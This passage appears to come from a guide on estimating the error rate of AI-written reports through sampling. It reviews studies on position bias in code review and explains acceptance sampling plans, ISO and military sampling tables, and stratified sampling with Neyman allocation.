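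Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. In the 26,685 that had review comments, files near the top of the list tended to get more comments than files near the bottom, with a correlation of about −0.2 between position and number of comments. The link remained after they controlled for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test. Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, found a weaker correlation of −0.12 in 9,475 reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a commercial programming tool.

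Comment counts can't show whether reviewers check later files less closely, because the counts also depend on how many problems each file has. If later files had fewer problems, they would get fewer comments even from a reviewer who checked every file equally closely.

Fregnan and colleagues therefore asked 106 developers to review a change to five short files, without telling them that two of the files contained a planted bug. About half the developers saw one of these two files first and the other last, and the rest saw the two swapped. Any difference in how often people found the same bug must then come from its position or from chance.

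| Planted bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The corner-case bug was a discount rule that left out one customer level. Developers' chance of finding it fell from 61% to 36%, or by about two fifths, when it was in the last file. Their odds of finding it, meaning the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it, fell by 64%.

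The other bug was a missing "break" command, which made the program run on into the wrong case. Developers also found this one less often when it was in the last file, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of position.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the two bugs take different amounts of effort to find. To find the faulty discount rule, a developer had to read the documentation and compare it with the code. The missing command is a familiar pattern that a developer can notice without following the rest of the code. If they are right, late factual errors in an AI report may be easy to miss, because finding one usually means comparing the claim with a source. A garbled sentence or an empty table cell would be easier to notice, like the missing command.

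The developers also kept the first file on screen longer, for an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1 for the last. When asked about the corner-case bug, 73% said the file's position hadn't affected whether they found it.

The viewing times can be used to estimate roughly how much drifting attention biases the measured error rate. Suppose a reviewer of the example report is 71% as likely to check a claim in the last 400 as one in the first 600, which is the ratio of the two viewing times. The reviewer would then find an error rate of about 3.2% instead of 3.8%. This bias is much smaller than the one from running out of time at claim 100. However, the experiment had only five short files, and attention may drift further over a long report.

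It also isn't clear whether the developers who missed the late bug skipped those lines or read them without noticing it. A reviewer who reads a wrong claim and passes it does more damage than one who skips it, because the claim then counts as checked and correct.

### Later bugs in real projects

If reviewers look less carefully at late files, they should miss more bugs in them. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for this in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that changed it fixed a bug in it. The share of such files rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth.

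This result is in the direction the argument predicts, but supports it only weakly. The correlation between position and later bugs was 0.022, close to zero, and is statistically significant only because the dataset is so large. The measure of missed bugs is also so broad that it covers more than half of all files. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the later fix might concern an older bug or a new requirement, unrelated to the earlier review.

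The rise has other possible explanations. Rahman and colleagues didn't control for how complex each file was or how often developers changed it, and alphabetical order may consistently put some kinds of file early or late. Pull request size could also affect the result, because only larger pull requests have files in the later positions. The rate of later bugs varied much more with size than with position, from over 60% in pull requests with two or three files to 35% in those with ten.

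In an earlier survey by the same group, only 42% of reviewers said they went through files in the default order, so a file's position on the screen doesn't reliably show what a reviewer read first.

The experiment is better evidence than either set of project records, even though it is thousands of times smaller, because it put the same bug in different positions. Rahman and colleagues confuse odds with probability when they say that developers were 64% more likely to detect bugs in the first file, and they leave out that the effect appeared for only one of the two bugs.

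### Samples picked by eye

A reviewer who knows about front-loading might skip around the document and pick claims that seem typical. Auditors call this *haphazard selection*. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* allows it if the auditor avoids conscious bias, such as always choosing or always avoiding the first or last entries on a page. The same guidance ordinarily rules out *block selection*, which means taking a run of neighbouring entries, such as the first 100 claims of a report.

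When people select items haphazardly, they can follow habits they don't notice. Some audit experts used to recommend making up for this by taking up to twice as many items. Hall, Herron and colleagues tested that advice in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size* (2001). They had 142 people pick samples by eye from two sets of items, and checked whether people picked some kinds of item too often and whether this improved as the samples grew. In a summary for accountants, Hall and Herron advised auditors to rethink their heavy reliance on haphazard samples and to use random selection for critical work.

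The bias formula gives a reason to doubt the old advice. If people pick twice as many items but keep the same habits, every item's chance of selection doubles. The covariance and the average chance also double, so the bias doesn't change.

Checks could be spread over the whole document and still be front-loaded. Suppose a reviewer checks only the first sentence of each section of a long report. In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied, the first sentence was much more accurate than the rest. If the same is true of sections in a report, this reviewer would badly underestimate the error rate.

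Checking the figures that look suspicious can instead overestimate the error rate. In another of Lijo's tests, an AI reviewer that could look up only one figure in a brief chose an incorrect one 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. This is a good way to find errors, but an error rate estimated from those lookups would be about double the true one. A reviewer who checks both suspicious figures and random ones should keep the two sets of results separate.

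### AI reviewers may lean towards the end

People increasingly use AI for the first read, and AI reviewers may not favour the opening. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, by tracing each criticism to the part of the paper it was about. Only 8.4% of human reviewers' criticisms of papers for the 2021 to 2024 conferences involved the appendix, compared with 62% for four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on newer papers. Most of the AI criticisms that involved the appendix also concerned the main text, and 14% of all AI criticisms were about the appendix alone.

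The human share has since risen to 27.6% in reviews written in 2026. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that reviewers are passing on criticisms from AI tools, although the timing alone can't prove it.

These figures show where criticism falls, not where reviewers find errors, since a person may read an appendix closely and decide that its faults aren't worth mentioning. Conference papers also differ from AI-written reports. Still, the difference between human and AI reviewers is large enough to doubt that they read the same way. If an AI reviewer made 62 of its 100 checks in the last 400 claims of the example report, it would find an error rate of about 5.3%, which is too high.

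Some AI reviewers may neglect the middle instead. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads a PDF by running a text-extraction command. If the output is too long, the software keeps the beginning and the end and cuts the middle, which the model then has to request. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), AI models tested on financial documents were best at detecting errors near the end and worst at detecting those in the middle. Having a computer pick the claims at random for an AI reviewer to check would at least stop the reviewer from choosing where to look.

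### If the opening matters most

One argument for checking the beginning first is that readers care most about it. A busy manager may read only the executive summary, where a false claim could do more harm than ten in an appendix. Ghosh and colleagues make a similar point about peer review, where a list of small faults in the appendix can distract from whether the paper's main idea is good.

That is a good reason to check the opening carefully, but it doesn't make the opening's error rate a good estimate for the rest. Giving the opening claims more weight would bring the report's overall error rate close to the opening's only if the weights were extreme. If each of the first 100 claims in the example report counts five times as much as each later claim, the weighted error rate is still 3.0%, three times what the reviewer found. To bring it down to 1.5%, each opening claim would have to count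 about 47 times as much.

The opening may also depend on later sections. If the summary quotes a total from a cost table in chapter nine, checking that the two figures match shows only that the AI copied the total correctly. To know whether the total is right, the reviewer has to check the table itself, which would be in the part of the example report where errors are most common.

### If the model errs early

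The other objection is that some models make more of their errors early. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the first fifth of Llama's summaries scored 0.04 to 0.08 higher than the whole at all eight source lengths. Mistral's first fifth scored lower than the whole at seven of the eight. On sources of 3,000 tokens, for instance, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.80 for the whole summary. These are support scores rather than error counts, but they suggest that reading from the start would underestimate Llama's error rate and overestimate Mistral's.

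Checking from the beginning underestimates the error rate only when errors are more common later in the document. If errors are spread evenly, the estimate is unbiased. If they are concentrated early, the estimate is too high, which could lead a reviewer to reject a usable document. A reviewer could correct for the bias by working out how the error rate changes through the document, but that requires checking the late claims anyway.

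## Accepting or rejecting a document from a random sample

After checking a random sample, a reviewer can use acceptance sampling to decide whether to use the document or send it back, based on the number of errors in the sample. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on the method, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed tables for it at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1920s and early 1930s. The method works for anything an inspector can count as right or wrong. For example, *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) applies it to batches of labelled data.

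### A sample size and an acceptance number

The simplest plan has two numbers. The sample size, n, is the number of randomly chosen claims the reviewer checks. The *acceptance number*, c, is the most errors the sample can contain for the document to pass. With n = 100 and c = 1, a document passes if the reviewer finds no more than one error in the 100 claims.

The chance of passing depends on the document's error rate, p. Any particular sequence of n checks that contains i errors has probability p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i). There are C(n, i) such sequences, because the i errors can fall on any of the n checks. The document passes if i is anywhere from 0 to c, so

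P(pass) = sum over i = 0 to c of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i).

This is the *binomial* formula. With c = 0 it reduces to (1 − p)^n, the chance of a clean sample. With n = 100 and c = 1 it has two terms:

P(pass) = (1 − p)^100 + 100 × p × (1 − p)^99.

At the example report's error rate of 3.8%, the terms are 0.021 and 0.082, so the report passes about 10% of the time. If the reviewer checks the first 100 claims instead, where the error rate is 1%, it passes about 74% of the time.

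The binomial formula assumes that every check has the same chance of finding an error. That isn't quite true of a finite document, because each claim the reviewer checks changes the mix of those that remain. If D of the N claims are wrong, the exact chance comes from the *hypergeometric* formula:

P(pass) = sum over i = 0 to c of C(D, i) × C(N − D, n − i) / C(N, n).

For the example report, it gives 9.1% instead of 10.3%. The difference matters more when the sample is a large part of the whole, as it often is in a short section.

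The two formulas also have different uses. *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that the hypergeometric suits a single isolated *lot*, the batch that the inspector accepts or rejects as a whole, while the binomial suits a process that keeps producing lots. A reviewer should therefore use the hypergeometric to judge one report and the binomial to judge the system that writes the reports.

### The operating characteristic curve

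A plan's *operating characteristic curve* shows the chance that a document passes at each possible error rate. The table gives points on the curves of three plans, each based on checking 100 randomly chosen claims from a document of 1,000.

| Wrong claims | Passes if c = 0 | Passes if c = 1 | Passes if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (0.5%) | 59% | 92% | almost always |
| 10 (1%) | 35% | 74% | 99% |
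| 20 (2%) | 12% | 39% | 87% |
| 38 (3.8%) | 2% | 9% | 46% |
| 50 (5%) | 0.4% | 3% | 24% |
| 80 (8%) | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 3% |

Ideally, the curve would stay at 100% up to the reviewer's limit and then drop to zero, but only a full check achieves that. With a sample, the curve slopes, so some acceptable documents are rejected and some unacceptable ones are accepted. A plan that tolerates no errors in the sample rejects about two thirds of documents that are 99% correct. Tolerating three errors lets the example report through nearly half the time.

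### Two limits and two risks

A reviewer needs two error rates to choose between such plans. The *acceptable quality limit*, or AQL, is the highest error rate that the reviewer is happy to accept routinely. The *rejectable level* is a higher rate that the reviewer wants to accept only rarely. A document with an error rate between the two may be accepted or rejected.

The *producer's risk* is the chance that a document at the acceptable limit fails, and the *consumer's risk* is the chance that a document at the rejectable level passes. By convention these are 5% and 10%. In manufacturing, the two risks fall on different companies, but an organisation that checks its own AI reports bears both, since it has to do the needless rework and deal with the consequences of missed errors.

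The plan n = 100, c = 1 passes about 95% of documents with a 0.4% error rate and about 10% of those with a 3.7% error rate. The example report's error rate is almost exactly the higher of these, which is the plan's rejectable level. But the plan is hard on decent documents, failing about a quarter of those with a 1% error rate.

A reviewer can also start from the limits and work out the plan. NIST sets this up as two equations, one for the chance of passing at each limit, with n and c as the unknowns. Because n and c must be whole numbers, the equations rarely have an exact solution, but it's easy to search for a plan that meets both requirements. The table uses limits of 1% and 5% with the usual risks. For each acceptance number, it gives the smallest sample that keeps the consumer's risk at or below 10%, using the binomial formula.

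| Acceptance number | Smallest sample | Chance of passing at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 64% |
| 1 | 77 | 82% |
| 2 | 105 | 91% |
| 3 | 132 | 96% |

The search ends at n = 132, c = 3, the first plan that accepts at least 95% of documents whose error rate is at the acceptable limit. For a document with 1,000 claims, the exact formula gives a slightly smaller sample.

That is still more than the 100 checks available for the example report. The closest plan within that limit is n = 100, c = 2, which passes 93% of documents with a 1% error rate and 11% of those with a 5% error rate. It would pass the example report about a quarter of the time. A reviewer who finds that too high has to lower the rejectable level, which requires more checks or causes more false alarms.

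The closer the acceptable and rejectable levels are, the larger the sample must be. In one of the textbook chapter's examples, with 500 items and an acceptable level of 5%, lowering the rejectable level from 15% to 8% raises the sample size from 51 to 226.

Serious errors deserve a lower limit than minor ones. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), better known as MIL-STD-105E, divides defects into critical, major and minor, and lets the buyer set a different limit for each group. A reviewer could reject a medical summary for a single wrong dose but tolerate three misspelt names, using the same 100 checks for both.

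A pass is still not an estimate of the error rate, and the reviewer should correct any errors found in a document that passes.

### What to do with a document that fails

In factories, one common response to a failed lot is to inspect every item in it and replace the bad ones. The textbook chapter calls this *rectification* and gives the average number of checks as

n + (1 − P(pass)) × (N − n).

For the example report with n = 100 and c = 1, this comes to about 918 checks. If the reviewer corrects every error found, the average error rate after the review is only about 0.3%. The rate is that low because the reviewer checks the whole report about nine times out of ten, which someone with time for only 100 checks can't do.

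With AI, an easier but riskier response is having the model write the report again and drawing a new sample. If every new draft is as bad as the example report, each has a 9.1% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 61%. A draft that passes this way is no better than the others and passes only because its sample was lucky.

The international standards body ISO limits when a failed lot can be inspected again. *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), the part of its sampling standard for isolated lots, allows this only if the buyer is satisfied that the number of faults is now low enough, for instance after rework, and everyone involved agrees. For an AI report, that would mean finding out what went wrong and changing something, such as the sources or the instructions, before sampling again.

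### Why the positions of the errors don't matter

Moving the errors around doesn't change a document's chance of passing, because the hypergeometric formula contains the number of wrong claims but not their positions. The report with the same 38 errors spread evenly also passes 9.1% of the time.

This holds only if the reviewer draws the claims individually. If the reviewer instead checks 100 consecutive claims from a random starting point, more than half of the possible blocks lie entirely within the first 600 claims, where errors are rare. The example report then passes about 40% of the time, assuming the errors within each part are scattered at random.

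A random sample is therefore a fair test of the whole document, but a document with one bad section can still pass. Suppose a report makes 1,000 claims, and the only errors are ten among the 50 claims in its cost tables. Those tables are too unreliable to use, but the overall error rate is only 1%, so the report passes the plan n = 100, c = 1 about 74% of the time. On average, only five of the 100 checks fall in the tables.

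A plan that better judges the report as a whole makes this problem worse. The textbook chapter's plan of n = 134, c = 3 passes documents with a 1% error rate, such as this one, about 97% of the time. The plan is working as intended, because the reviewer asked whether the report's overall error rate was within the limit, and it was.

### Choosing what counts as a lot

The remedy is to split the document into several lots. The Department of Defense tells suppliers to form lots, as far as practicable, from items of a single type, made "under essentially the same conditions, and at essentially the same time". A long AI report often doesn't fit that description, because it may mix cost tables with background prose or combine sections written by different models.

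A reviewer can instead treat each section as a separate lot and accept or reject it based on its own random sample. The lots might be modules for code, or groups of bulk labels that share a topic or a set of instructions given to the model. The reviewer has to fix the boundaries before seeing any results, because afterwards it's usually possible to draw them around a stretch where no errors were found.

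ISO's plans for isolated lots show how much this can help. ISO indexes them mainly by the rejectable level, which it calls the *limiting quality*. At that level, the consumer's risk is about 10%. The table shows the plans for a limiting quality of 8% applied to the example report as one lot and as two.

| Lot | Plan | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 claims (3.8% wrong) | n = 50, c = 1 | 42% |
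| Claims 1–600 (1% wrong) | n = 50, c = 1 | 92% |
| Claims 601–1,000 (8% wrong) | n = 32, c = 0 | 6% |

When the whole report is one lot, it passes 42% of the time, even though the error rate among 400 of its claims is exactly the rate the plan is meant to catch. When the report is split into an early lot and a late lot, the early lot usually passes and the late lot nearly always fails. The two lots take 82 checks in total.

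The reviewer wouldn't know to split the report at claim 600, but splitting it in half still works fairly well. If the early errors are evenly spread, the second half contains 33 wrong claims in 500 and passes ISO's plan about 10% of the time. The first half passes only 72% of the time, because the plan allows no errors in the sample for lots of this size. The two halves take 64 checks in total.

More lots make it easier to isolate a bad section, but they quickly use up the budget. Suppose the reviewer wants 95% confidence that a section's error rate is below 8%. The number of clean checks this takes is the smallest n for which

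0.92^n ≤ 0.05,

which is 36. With ten sections, that makes 360 checks. The length of a section makes surprisingly little difference, because the sample size depends mostly on the error rate that the reviewer wants to rule out. By the exact formula, a section of 400 claims needs 35 clean checks and one of 100 claims needs 31. A budget of 100 checks is enough for two or three sections.

False alarms also add up across sections. Suppose a report has ten sections of 100 claims each, with exactly one wrong claim per section. This is a good report, with an error rate of 1%. But 36 random checks in a section have a 36% chance of finding the wrong claim, so the chance that all ten sections pass is only about 1%. On average, three or four fail. Allowing one error per section would avoid this, but by the binomial formula, each section would then need 58 checks to keep the same protection against an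 8% error rate.

So it makes sense to use separate lots for the few sections where a high error rate would do serious damage, and to group the rest. The reviewer can also check some sections more than others, as the next section of this report explains.

### The standard tables

Most inspectors look up their sampling plans in tables that grew out of the Second World War, rather than calculating their own. According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, the military standard MIL-STD-105A combined US Army and Navy tables with research from Columbia University in 1950. Its successor, 105D, became a US civilian standard in 1971 and, with minor changes, the international standard ISO 2859 in 1974. The US military issued its last version, 105E, in 1989 and dropped it in 1995, but the civilian versions remain in use.

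ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), or ISO 2859-1, is the main part of the ISO 2859 series and replaced the 1999 edition in January 2026. It adds rules for skipping the inspection of some lots when a producer has a consistently good record. It also explains how to calculate the operating characteristic curves instead of printing them.

To use the tables, the inspector chooses an acceptable quality limit and an inspection level, which sets how the sample size grows with the lot size. The tables then give the sample size, n, and the largest number of defective items allowed in the sample, c. For a lot of 2,000 items and a limit of 1.5%, the textbook chapter gives n = 125 and c = 5 at the usual inspection level.

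This plan is lenient. It allows five errors in 125 claims, which is 4% and well over the 1.5% limit. A report with 4% of its claims wrong would pass about 62% of the time. The tables are designed mainly to avoid rejecting good lots. They protect the buyer against bad ones largely through *switching rules*, which make inspection stricter when lots start to fail.

Under the Department of Defense's rules, inspection starts at the "normal" level. If two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, it switches to "tightened" inspection. In the example of 2,000 items, the sample stays at 125 but the acceptance number falls from 5 to 3. Inspection returns to normal after five lots in a row pass. If a total of five lots fail under tightened inspection, sampling stops until the supplier has fixed the problem. An optional "reduced" level is available for suppliers with a long run of good lots.

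Suppose a company receives a series of 2,000-claim reports, and 4% of the claims in each are wrong. Tightened inspection lowers a report's chance of passing from 62% to 26%. On average, the rules require the company to switch to tightened inspection after about six reports and to stop accepting reports after about seven more. By then, it has accepted around five bad reports.

How strict such a scheme is depends on the lot size as well as the acceptable limit. In *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D Sampling Scheme*, Brown and Rutemiller calculated how many lots would pass in the long run under an earlier version of the rules. With a limit of 0.4% and lots of 151 to 280 items, a supplier exactly at the limit would have 83% of its lots accepted, and one at three times the limit would have 40% accepted. For the largest lots they examined, the figures were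 98% and 13%.

### Treating one document as a stream of lots

The switching rules can't protect someone who has only one report to check. If that report is 4% wrong but passes under normal inspection, there are no later reports to reveal the problem. The Department of Defense says it designed its plans for a continuing series, and advises buyers of an isolated lot to choose a plan by its rejectable level instead. ASTM, another standards body, also finds tables based on the rejectable level best suited to cases where "interest centers on each lot separately". For a single AI report, ISO's isolated-lot plans or a plan calculated from two limits are therefore better than the main tables.

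Cutting a report into consecutive lots can produce a series too short for the switching rules to add anything to the separate verdicts. Suppose the reviewer cuts the example report into five lots of 200 claims and sets an acceptable limit of 1%. According to the textbook chapter, the tables require 50 checks per lot, or 250 in total, and allow one error per lot. The first three lots would usually pass and the last two would usually fail. Those two failures would trigger tightened inspection from the sixth lot onwards, but the report has only five lots.

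In a much longer document, the rules could lead a reviewer to check less just before the error rate rises. They allow reduced inspection after ten consecutive passes if the samples contained few enough errors and production is steady. A long, nearly flawless opening could meet the first two conditions, and the reviewer might assume the third. Methods that detect a change in the error rate are better suited to output that arrives in order.

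Both problems come from the assumption behind the scheme. Brown and Rutemiller describe the traditional assumption, which is that a process under control produces each item with the same probability of being defective. When that is true, the early lots are good evidence about the later ones, but they are misleading in a document whose error rate rises partway through.

Weekly AI reports in the same format, or daily batches of labels from the same model, come close to a steady stream. The main tables could work well for them, with each report or batch as one lot. ISO 2859-1 covers lots from one producer using one production process, and users apply it separately to each process. A new model version or a major change to the prompt arguably creates a new process, so a good record under the old process wouldn't justify reduced inspection of the new one.

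The scheme may still be less effective for AI than for factory goods. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), the previous edition, says the scheme is meant to push suppliers to keep up their quality "through the economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance". That pressure can work on a company that sells AI-written reports, but rejecting a report won't improve the model's later ones unless someone uses the result to change the model, its instructions or its sources.

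## Dividing the document by position and difficulty

Treating each section as a separate lot gives a verdict on each section. A reviewer who also wants one error rate for the whole document can use *stratified sampling*. The reviewer divides the document into parts, called *strata*, before checking anything, draws a separate random sample from each, and combines the results. If this last step is done correctly, some strata can get many more checks than others without biasing the overall estimate.

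Stratified sampling means checking some claims from every part of the document. People sometimes confuse it with *systematic sampling*, which means checking every k-th claim, or with *cluster sampling*, which means picking a few pages at random and checking every claim on them and none on the other pages.

### Checking every tenth claim

To check 100 of 1,000 claims systematically, the reviewer picks a random number from 1 to 10 and checks that claim and every tenth one after it. If the number is 7, the sample is claims 7, 17, 27 and so on. Every claim has a one in ten chance of being checked, so the sample's error rate matches the document's on average. In the example report, the sample always contains 60 of the first 600 claims and 40 of the last 400.

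The method fails when the document has a pattern that repeats at the same interval as the checks. Suppose a report consists of 100 tables with ten figures each, and the tenth figure is always a total. If 38 of the totals are wrong and everything else is right, a reviewer who checks every tenth claim starting at claim 10 will check only totals and find an error rate of 38%. A reviewer who starts at any of the first nine claims will find no errors. The ten possible starts average 3.8%, but no reviewer would get a result close to that.

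AI labelling can produce patterns like this because software often sends items to the model in batches of a fixed size. For *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2026) had GPT-5 assign 143,933 labels to uses of the verb "consider" in two centuries of American English. In early tests with 200 lines per batch, the model's performance dropped after about 100 lines, so they settled on batches of 100. If they had kept the larger batches, someone who checked every 200th line would have seen only one position in each batch, the same one every time. With half of the possible starting points, that check would have missed the weaker second half of every batch.

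A simple fix is to cut the document into runs of ten claims and pick one claim at random from each. This is a stratified sample with 100 small strata, and it covers the document just as evenly.

### Weighting the results

Let W be a stratum's share of all the claims in the document, and let r be the share of its checked claims that are wrong. The estimate of the overall error rate is

overall rate = sum over strata of W × r.

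Zuev (2013), in *Math 408, Lecture 19*, gives the variance of such an estimate when each sample is a small part of its stratum:

variance = sum over strata of W² × S² / n.

n is the number of checks in the stratum and S is the standard deviation within it. For claims that are either right or wrong, S = √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the stratum's true error rate. The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value.

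The formula contains no term for differences between strata because the reviewer has fixed how many checks each stratum gets. In a simple random sample of 100 claims from the example report, the number of late claims varies, falling between 35 and 45 about three quarters of the time. The estimate tends to be too high when the sample has more late claims than usual and too low when it has fewer. Stratifying removes this source of chance variation.

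It is easy to forget to weight each part's error rate by its share of the document's claims. Suppose the reviewer checks 36 of the first 600 claims in the example report and 64 of the last 400. On average, the early checks find 0.36 errors and the late ones 5.12. Dividing the total by 100 gives an error rate of about 5.5%, but the true rate is 3.8%. The formula for the bias of a front-loaded review applies here with the sign reversed, so the estimate is too high by 7 × (0.64 − 0.40), or about 1.7 percentage points. A reviewer who averages all the results in one spreadsheet column will make this mistake without noticing.

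Each early check represents 600/36, or about 17 claims, and each late check represents 400/64, or 6.25. If the reviewer finds one early error and five late ones, the estimate is about 17 + 31 = 48 errors in the report, or 4.8%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 6%.

A reviewer who has already drawn a simple random sample can still weight the results from each part by that part's true size. This gives most of the benefit of deciding in advance how many items to check in each part, as long as the reviewer didn't choose the boundary by looking at where the errors were.

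### How many checks each part should get

*Proportional allocation*, the obvious choice, divides the checks among the strata in proportion to the number of claims in each. The example report would get 60 early checks and 40 late ones.

*Neyman allocation* gives the most precise overall estimate for a fixed number of checks. It takes its name from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. One more check in a stratum lowers the variance by about W² × S² / n². If this gain is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a check there improves the estimate. At the best split the gains are equal, so W × S / n must be the same in every stratum. Each stratum should therefore get checks in proportion to its size times its standard deviation:

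checks in stratum h = total checks × N_h × S_h / (sum over all strata of N × S),

where N is the number of claims in a stratum. In the example report, S is √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.0995 in the early part and √(0.08 × 0.92) = 0.271 in the late part. Multiplying by 600 and 400 gives 59.7 and 108.5, so about 36 of the 100 checks should be early and 64 late.

The table compares this with other ways to split 100 checks. Standard errors are in percentage points.

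| Early and late checks | Standard error, whole report | Standard error, late part | Chance of finding no late errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 1.91 | 4.3 | 3% |
| 60 and 40 (proportional) | 1.88 | 4.3 | 3% |
| 50 and 50 | 1.75 | 3.8 | 1% |
| 36 and 64 (Neyman) | 1.68 | 3.4 | 0.3% |
| 20 and 80 | 1.80 | 3.0 | under 0.1% |
| 10 and 90 | 2.21 | 2.9 | under 0.1% |

(These standard errors ignore the small gain in precision from sampling a tenth of a finite document. Including it lowers the figure for a simple random sample to 1.81 and the one for Neyman allocation to 1.57.)

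Dividing the document improves the estimate of the overall error rate only modestly. Proportional allocation is barely more precise than a simple random sample, and Neyman allocation is about as precise as a simple random sample with 29 more checks. Dividing helps more in finding out whether the late part is bad. The risk of finding no errors there falls by a factor of ten. The chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that more than 2% of the late claims are wrong rises from about 63% with 40 late checks to 76% with 64.

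That leaves fewer checks for the early part. If 36 early checks are all clean, the upper bound on the early error rate is still 8%, which is the actual rate in the bad part. With 60 clean checks, the bound would be about 5%. Proportional allocation would be better for a colleague who uses only the opening chapters.

Tests on real AI outputs show gains of a similar size. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) sorted test questions into five strata by how uncertain a stand-in model was about each answer. Checking each stratum in proportion to its size reduced the mean squared error to about 91% of its value under plain random sampling. An approximate Neyman allocation reduced it to about 84%, so the typical error was only about 9% smaller than under plain random sampling.

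Neyman allocation requires the error rates that the reviewer is trying to find, but a rough guess is good enough. Only the ratio of the standard deviations matters, and for low error rates this is close to the square root of the ratio of the error rates. A reviewer who guessed that late claims were wrong four times as often as early ones, when the true factor is eight, would make 43 early checks and 57 late ones. The standard error would be 1.70 points, close to the minimum of 1.68.

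The split should also depend on checking time, because a hard claim may take much longer to check than an easy one. When times differ, the standard rule divides each stratum's share by the square root of the time one check takes. If each late claim in the example report took four times as long as an early one, the reviewer should check about equal numbers of each. In the time that 100 early checks would take, the reviewer could check roughly 22 early and 20 late claims.

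For a reviewer who mainly wants to compare the parts, the lecture notes *Stratified Sampling* recommend the same number of checks in every stratum. They warn that this makes the overall estimate less precise, but in the example report it makes the estimate more precise than proportional allocation would, because the smaller part has the higher error rate.

### Choosing the strata

Good strata separate claims likely to be wrong from those likely to be right, based on something the reviewer knows before checking.

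Dividing the document by position takes the least work, and the boundary doesn't need to be exact. If the reviewer splits the example report at claim 500 instead of 600, the best allocation is 29 checks in the first part and 71 in the second, and the standard error is still only 1.74 points. If the reviewer has no idea where a rise might begin, halves or thirds are a reasonable choice.

The type of section may be a better predictor of errors than its position. Cost tables, legal terms and statistics from several sources probably belong in separate strata, because error rates vary so much by subject. Dividing by both type and position, for instance into early prose, late prose, early tables and late tables, also helps separate the effect of position from that of content.

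Reviewers can also divide the claims by how hard their sources are to use. A date copied from a single named page is easy for the AI to get right and for the reviewer to check, while a growth rate calculated from two reports with different accounting years is harder for both. Reading 1,000 claims to sort them into easy and hard would take a long time, but a crude rule, such as whether a claim cites more than one source, can be quick to apply.

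For bulk labels, "late" can mean late in the whole job or late in a batch. After GPT-5 had finished labelling, Morin and Marttinen Larsson checked a sample stratified by decade and genre, with about 85 strata. For material without such divisions, they recommend using each batch as a stratum. That would guard against a few failed batches, but it wouldn't show whether the model gets worse towards the end of every batch. To test that, the reviewer should put the first half of every batch in one stratum and the second half of every batch in another.

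Their results also show the limits of fine divisions. In their first task, 1,440 of 1,454 checked labels (99.04%) were right, but only 91.3% were right in the worst of the 85 strata. That stratum may be no worse than the others, since two errors in 23 labels would give 91.3%. With about 17 checks per stratum and an error rate of 1% everywhere, chance alone would produce about one stratum with two or more errors. Using 85 strata is fine for spreading the checks, but each stratum has far too few checks to judge separately.

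Some reviewers can also divide the document by the model's own uncertainty or by a score from another AI. This works only if the scores are related to where people find errors. In one dataset in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), human judgments did not vary within the five lowest-scoring strata, so a reviewer could check few items there and lose almost nothing. In another dataset in the paper, people judged only 77% of the items in the highest-scoring stratum positively, so a reviewer who took high scores as a sign of certainty would have checked too few items there.

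Sending more human reviews to the strata where an AI judge is less reliable can reduce the total needed only modestly, even when the judge is reliable on some strata and poor on others. In one set of calculations in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), the judge explained 80% of the variation in human ratings in one stratum and 10% in the other. Sending more reviews to the second stratum cut the number needed by up to 12.9%.

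### Claims that a computer has checked

Sometimes software has already checked part of an output, for example by running tests on some of the code or comparing some of the figures with a database. The claims it checked should have their own stratum, because they are probably much less likely to be wrong.

The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 are a large example. An internal AI model produced the results, and a reviewer would naturally ask whether each manuscript's main result is right. Around 45% of the manuscripts, or about 325, came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The other 400 or so came without Lean code.

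A reviewer with time to check 50 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts could sensibly spend most of it on those without Lean code. A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts the day after their release, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes. None of the three had Lean code.

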